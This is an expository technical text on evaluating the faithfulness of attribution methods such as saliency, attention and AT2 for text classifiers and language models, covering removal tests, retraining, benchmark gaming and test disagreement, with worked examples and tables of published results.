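Suppose a classifier gives "what a waste of time" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and gives altered versions of the text these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| without "waste" | 0.60 |
| without "time" | 0.90 |
| without both | 0.30 |
| "waste" alone | 0.70 |
| "time" alone | 0.40 |

Method A ranks "waste" first and "time" second, and method B reverses them. When the test removes one token, A's comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and B's is 0.05. When the test keeps one token, A's sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 and B's is 0.55. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so A scores better on both measures. With two tokens, the methods select the same pair, so their scores are equal.

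A deletion curve uses the whole ranking. The researcher removes the tokens one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the probability after each step. If the remaining three steps bring the probability to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, the curve for A averages 0.42 and the curve for B averages 0.47. A lower average is better, because the probability should fall early. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts from an empty text and puts the tokens back in order of rank, so the probability should rise early. Some researchers instead plot how often the model's answer changes, which makes a high score good for deletion and bad for insertion.

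### Saliency's scores on generative models

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* defines a token's influence as the effect of removing it. The paper divides the text before a response into sources, which can be single tokens or whole sentences, and removes a source by hiding it from the model's attention. Its top-5 drop is the fall in the log-probability of a response sentence when the five highest-scoring sources are removed. If the log-probability falls from −2 to −8, the drop is 6, and the sentence becomes about 400 times less likely.

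The paper's other measure, the linear datamodeling score, repeatedly hides about half of the sources at random. Each time, the sum of the remaining sources' scores serves as a prediction of how probable the response will be. The measure is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities. It depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 imply that the first source supports the response more than the other two together, whereas scores of 5, 3 and 3 imply the opposite, even though the order is the same.

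The gradient baseline takes the L1 norm of the gradient of the response's log-probability for each token and sums the norms within each source. The paper's own method, AT2, learns one weight for each attention head and sums the weighted attention. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. They also used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for which the sources included the model's written reasoning. With 400 examples from each dataset, AT2 consistently beat the gradient baseline on both measures.

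The gradient baseline performed worse partly because it sums gradient norms. A norm is never negative, so the baseline predicts that every source makes the response more likely. Summing norms also gives a long sentence a higher score than a short one, other things being equal. The experiments did not include the signed dot product, which has neither problem.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested the plain gradient and gradient × input on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one experiment they deleted 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's answer changed, where higher figures are better. Two of the datasets contain film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

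| Method | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST-2 | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.306 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.349 | 0.258 |
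| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

On BoolQ, both gradient methods beat attention and Value Zeroing. On film reviews, the plain gradient does no better than random scores, while attention does much better. Averaging over the three datasets hides this difference and makes saliency look moderately good on all of them.

Saliency does better on the insertion test with the same reviews. When Huang and Chan restored the tokens in order of the plain gradient, Llama's answer on IMDb differed from the original 13.6% of the time on average, compared with 17.2% for a random order. For Mistral, the figures were 10.6% and 18.5%. Saliency therefore seems to find words that are enough to restore the answer, but not the words whose removal would change it. Redundant clues can produce this pattern, but they can't fully explain it here, because attention and Value Zeroing did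 well on deletion with the same reviews.

Saliency is still faster to compute than some of its competitors. For one IMDb review on Llama, Huang and Chan measured 0.63 seconds for the plain gradient, 6.5 for Integrated Gradients and 45 for Value Zeroing. Attention was faster than all three, at 0.31 seconds.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* is weaker evidence because it uses only seven prompts, one of them a question with a false premise, so a few unusual responses could determine how the methods rank. It compares its own score with gradient × input and four other methods on six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure called infidelity. The new score was usually better than the others or close to them.

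### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting "waste" and "time" from "what a waste of time" leaves "what a of", which rarely appears in a language model's training data. If the model's output changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unusual text that remains. A removal test can't separate the two, and the effect of unusual text may be larger for one method's selections than for another's.

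*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed retraining as a solution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes a saliency map for every training image, overwrites the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. Images with missing pixels are then normal for the new network. If its accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image could not supply. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

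Retraining replaces one problem with another, because the new network is not the one the researcher wanted to explain. Suppose "dull" and "boring" always appear together in reviews, and the original classifier uses only "dull". A faithful method ranks "dull" first. After the researcher removes "dull" from every review and retrains, the new classifier learns to use "boring", and its accuracy hardly falls. The faithful method then looks as bad as a random one.

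Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) adapted the procedure to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked a share of the tokens, retrained the model, recomputed the scores on the new model and repeated the cycle. In the example, the second round would find "boring", and accuracy would then fall. Across eight datasets, they found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a ranking of methods for one model and task may not hold for another.

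The repeated version is fairer to methods that find one of several redundant clues, but it evaluates a method over a sequence of models. Tomsett and colleagues point out that repeated training takes a lot of compute and that ROAR can't assess the explanation of an individual input. A moderator therefore can't use either version to check whether one heatmap is right.

Another approach is to replace the removed token with plausible text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* scores a token by comparing the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when that token is unknown. To compute the second probability, the method tries every token in the vocabulary in that position and weights each result by the probability the model assigns to that token given the rest of the prompt, so strange substitutions get almost no weight. This requires a calculation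 for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Weighting by plausibility also changes what the score measures. If the context makes a word nearly certain, the likely replacements are mostly the word itself, so its score will be close to zero even if the model depends heavily on it.

### Higher scores without better explanations

Because altered texts look different from ordinary ones, a model can treat them differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that exploiting this can greatly raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

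In the earlier example, Method A had a comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.25. Suppose a developer trains the classifier to recognise the altered texts and to give "negative" a probability of 0 when the selected word is missing and 0.95 when only that word remains. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.95 and sufficiency falls to a perfect 0, although the classifier handles the original review exactly as before and the heatmap is unchanged. The scores therefore depend partly on how the classifier handles altered texts, which its users never see.

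This matters most when someone compares explanations of different models, for instance to show that a new training method makes a model more explainable. If all the attribution methods explain the same model, they are at least tested against the same behaviour on altered text.

Even then, the comparison can be unfair, as Huang and Chan found with two widely used measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. These are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that avoid a sharp cut-off between kept and removed tokens. Each token has a score between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps the token's embedding with a probability equal to that score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Soft-NC uses the score as the probability of removing the embedding instead. Both measures then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after these changes.

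The number of words kept therefore depends on their average score, which is unrelated to their ranking. On IMDb reviews with Llama, the expected number of words kept was 80 for random scores, 21 for the plain gradient, 19 for gradient × input and 8 for Value Zeroing. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.087 for the plain gradient and 0.032 for Value Zeroing, so by this measure random scores explain Llama better than saliency does.

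To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words out of three on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, keep 1.6 words on average, and the ranking of the words stays the same. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher values are better. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines attention with gradients inside the network.

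| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
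| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

With the correction, saliency is clearly better than random scores at sufficiency on all three models. At comprehensiveness, it roughly matches them on Mistral and the larger Llama. It appears to do better on the smaller Llama largely because of BoolQ, where the scores are large enough to dominate the average. On SST-2, the plain gradient has lower comprehensiveness than random scores on every model, which matches the deletion and insertion results. Huang and Chan add that methods beat random scores mainly when the test keeps or removes more than half of the text, and they aren't sure why.

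Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness throughout, but its lead over attention on the 70-billion-parameter model is only 0.004. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried several values for the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines and kept the one that did best on the same measures they use to compare the methods. A lead this small could come from this tuning alone.

### Errors of sign

A removal test can also fail to distinguish words that support the output from words that oppose it. Soft-NS and Soft-NC use the Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities, which is never negative, so a word that opposes the output counts as much as one that supports it. Ordinary comprehensiveness records the direction of the change, but it is measured after removing many words together. Suppose a method ranks "dull" as the word that most supports the label "positive", but removing it raises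 the label's probability from 0.80 to 0.90. If also removing the next two words lowers the probability to 0.50, the comprehensiveness for all three words is 0.30, a fairly good score that hides the mistake about "dull".

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checks an explanation directly by removing the feature with the largest absolute score. The explanation fails if the model's confidence rises when that feature's score was positive, or falls when it was negative. The results are averaged over three ways of removing a feature: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask.

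For recurrent and convolutional classifiers, as well as two simpler models that answer questions about images, gradient × input failed on 12 per cent of inputs, Integrated Gradients on 10 per cent, attention on 31 per cent and random scores on 43 per cent. Attention can't do well on this test because its weights are always positive. For two transformers, gradient × input failed on 50 per cent of inputs, slightly more than the 47 per cent for random scores, so the sign it gave its most important feature was no more reliable than chance.

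Both transformers answer questions about images, so the 50 per cent figure may not apply to BERT or to text generators. But Liu and colleagues also found more failures as they added layers to the simpler text models, which is a reason to expect failures in deep networks generally. Layer normalization may also contribute, if it reduces the signed scores to rounding error.

Explanations that passed the check and explanations that failed it had nearly the same distributions of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other common measures. Good removal scores are therefore little evidence that a method's signs are right. The check covers only one feature per input, and the direction of that feature's effect can depend on the words around it, as in "not bad".

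### Tests that favour their own kind

Ju and colleagues objected that masking a token and measuring the result is already an attribution method. The consequence is easy to see when the test removes a single token. Leave-one-out ranks first the token whose removal lowers the output most, so no method can beat it on comprehensiveness, provided both use the same replacement. Other tests have their own built-in winners:

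| Test | Scores that do best by construction |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness with one token removed | leave-one-out with the same replacement |
| Infidelity with whole tokens removed at random | a linear model fitted to those removals |
| Infidelity with tiny changes to the embeddings | the gradient |
| Correlation with saliency | saliency |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict when the input is changed and the change that occurs. For tiny changes to the input, the gradient predicts the change in output almost perfectly, so saliency would do best on this test. When whole tokens are removed, a regression on removals does best. The outcome therefore depends largely on the size of the change the researcher chooses.

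AT2's training hides random sources with the same attention mask as the evaluation and maximises the correlation between predicted and actual effects. The linear datamodeling score is nearly the same quantity, measured on new examples. The score is therefore a fair test of the claim that AT2 predicts the effects of removal with little compute. After a training run that takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, AT2 explains a new response in less than half the time of one forward pass. But the score is a fair test of whether AT2 or the gradient better describes what the model uses only if "uses" is defined by the effects of removal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* openly accepts that definition. It also reports a more independent result on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset with many irrelevant passages. Models answered more accurately when given only the passages AT2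 selected than when given the full context.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) allows a check for favouritism because it judges the same methods with and without removal. One method, perturbation, replaces a sentence of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the drop in the response's log-probability. The deletion test makes the same replacement, sentence by sentence, and tracks the response's probability. For the other test, coverage, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems, so they knew which sentences were necessary. Coverage is the share of necessary sentences that each receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. The table shows the results on these problems. Lower is better for deletion and higher for coverage.

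| Model | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, perturbation | Coverage, Integrated Gradients | Coverage, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.257 | 0.289 | 0.551 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.160 | 0.262 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.310 | 0.238 | 0.382 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.204 | 0.195 | 0.582 | 0.230 |

Perturbation wins the deletion test on three of the four models and in all four comparisons on two other datasets. Integrated Gradients wins on coverage for three of the four models. On both Qwen models, a different method wins each test, as we would expect if the deletion test favoured the method that uses the same replacement as the test.

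Coverage is also biased, because it rewards scores that spread evenly over the necessary sentences, and a model may not depend on them equally. A sentence can also be necessary for solving a problem even though the model did not use it. Walker and Ewetz did not include the plain gradient, so their results concern saliency only through a related method.

Huang and Chan made a similar comparison, with less clear results. They ran the comprehensiveness test twice, once letting the model recompute its attention on the altered text and once holding attention at its original values. Value Zeroing also holds attention fixed when it removes a token's content. On Llama 8B, it ranked eighth of nine methods when attention was recomputed and first when attention was held fixed. But on Mistral, holding attention fixed moved it from third place to the lower half. Sharing a procedure with the test evidently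 helps a method's ranking in some cases but doesn't guarantee a high one.

### When the tests disagree

Tomsett and colleagues measured how much such choices affect the results. They trained an image classifier and scored four attribution methods, plus an edge detector that doesn't use the network. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input and SHAP did best. When they removed the least relevant first, which should change the output slowly, the order reversed, with gradient × input last and the edge detector among the best. This is partly because methods with signed scores rank pixels that oppose the predicted class lowest, and removing those pixels also changes the output.

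The tests were also inconsistent from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. A common threshold for reliability is 0.65. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37, and replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered it to 0.13. An average score over a dataset is therefore a poor guide to which method best explains a given image. They tested one network, using only images, and present their results as showing that the tests can fail, not as an estimate of how often they do.

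Shanklin and colleagues argue that some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurement. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders when a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring". Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full text. The probability is 0.90 with "dull" alone, and still 0.93 without "dull" because "boring" remains. It is 0.50 with "film" alone, and 0.80 without "film" because the sentence is broken. Selecting "dull" is better on sufficiency, since keeping only that word lowers the probability by 0.05, compared with 0.45 for "film". Selecting "film" is better on comprehensiveness, since removing it lowers the probability by 0.15, compared with 0.02 for "dull".

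They also prove that infidelity can rank two sets of scores in the opposite order from either measure. One reason is that infidelity depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the output is 0.3a + 0.2b, both inputs equal 1, and one input is removed at random. The scores (3, 2) rank the inputs correctly but are ten times larger than the actual changes in output, so their infidelity is 5.27. The scores (0.2, 0.3) rank the inputs incorrectly but have an infidelity of 0.01. The first pair is therefore better by comprehensiveness but worse by infidelity.

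They propose writing every test as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response to each comparison, and how to combine the results. Infidelity compares the original input with randomly changed versions, counts a response as favourable if the scores predicted it accurately, and averages the results. A developer or auditor then has to justify each choice by what the explanation is for, what the rules of the setting require and whose interests are at stake. ROAR does not fit this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

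Shanklin and colleagues apply this scheme to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. One bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their average contribution under a form of Shapley value. They find that the purpose and form of the notice support some of the choices in that procedure but leave others open, and that the procedure's mathematical properties do not settle the open ones. The scheme therefore narrows the options but does not always leave only one, so two careful auditors could still choose different tests.

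When someone appeals the removal of their post, they may ask the moderator whether it would have stayed up without a certain sentence. Comprehensiveness addresses this question by comparing the post with a version that lacks the sentence. If the moderator plans to read only the highlighted passage, the relevant test is sufficiency, which measures whether that passage alone would lead the model to flag the post. Judging methods by correlation with saliency in effect compares the post with versions whose embeddings differ by tiny amounts. That comparison doesn't help the poster or the moderator, but it might help a researcher studying how a model responds to small changes in its embeddings.
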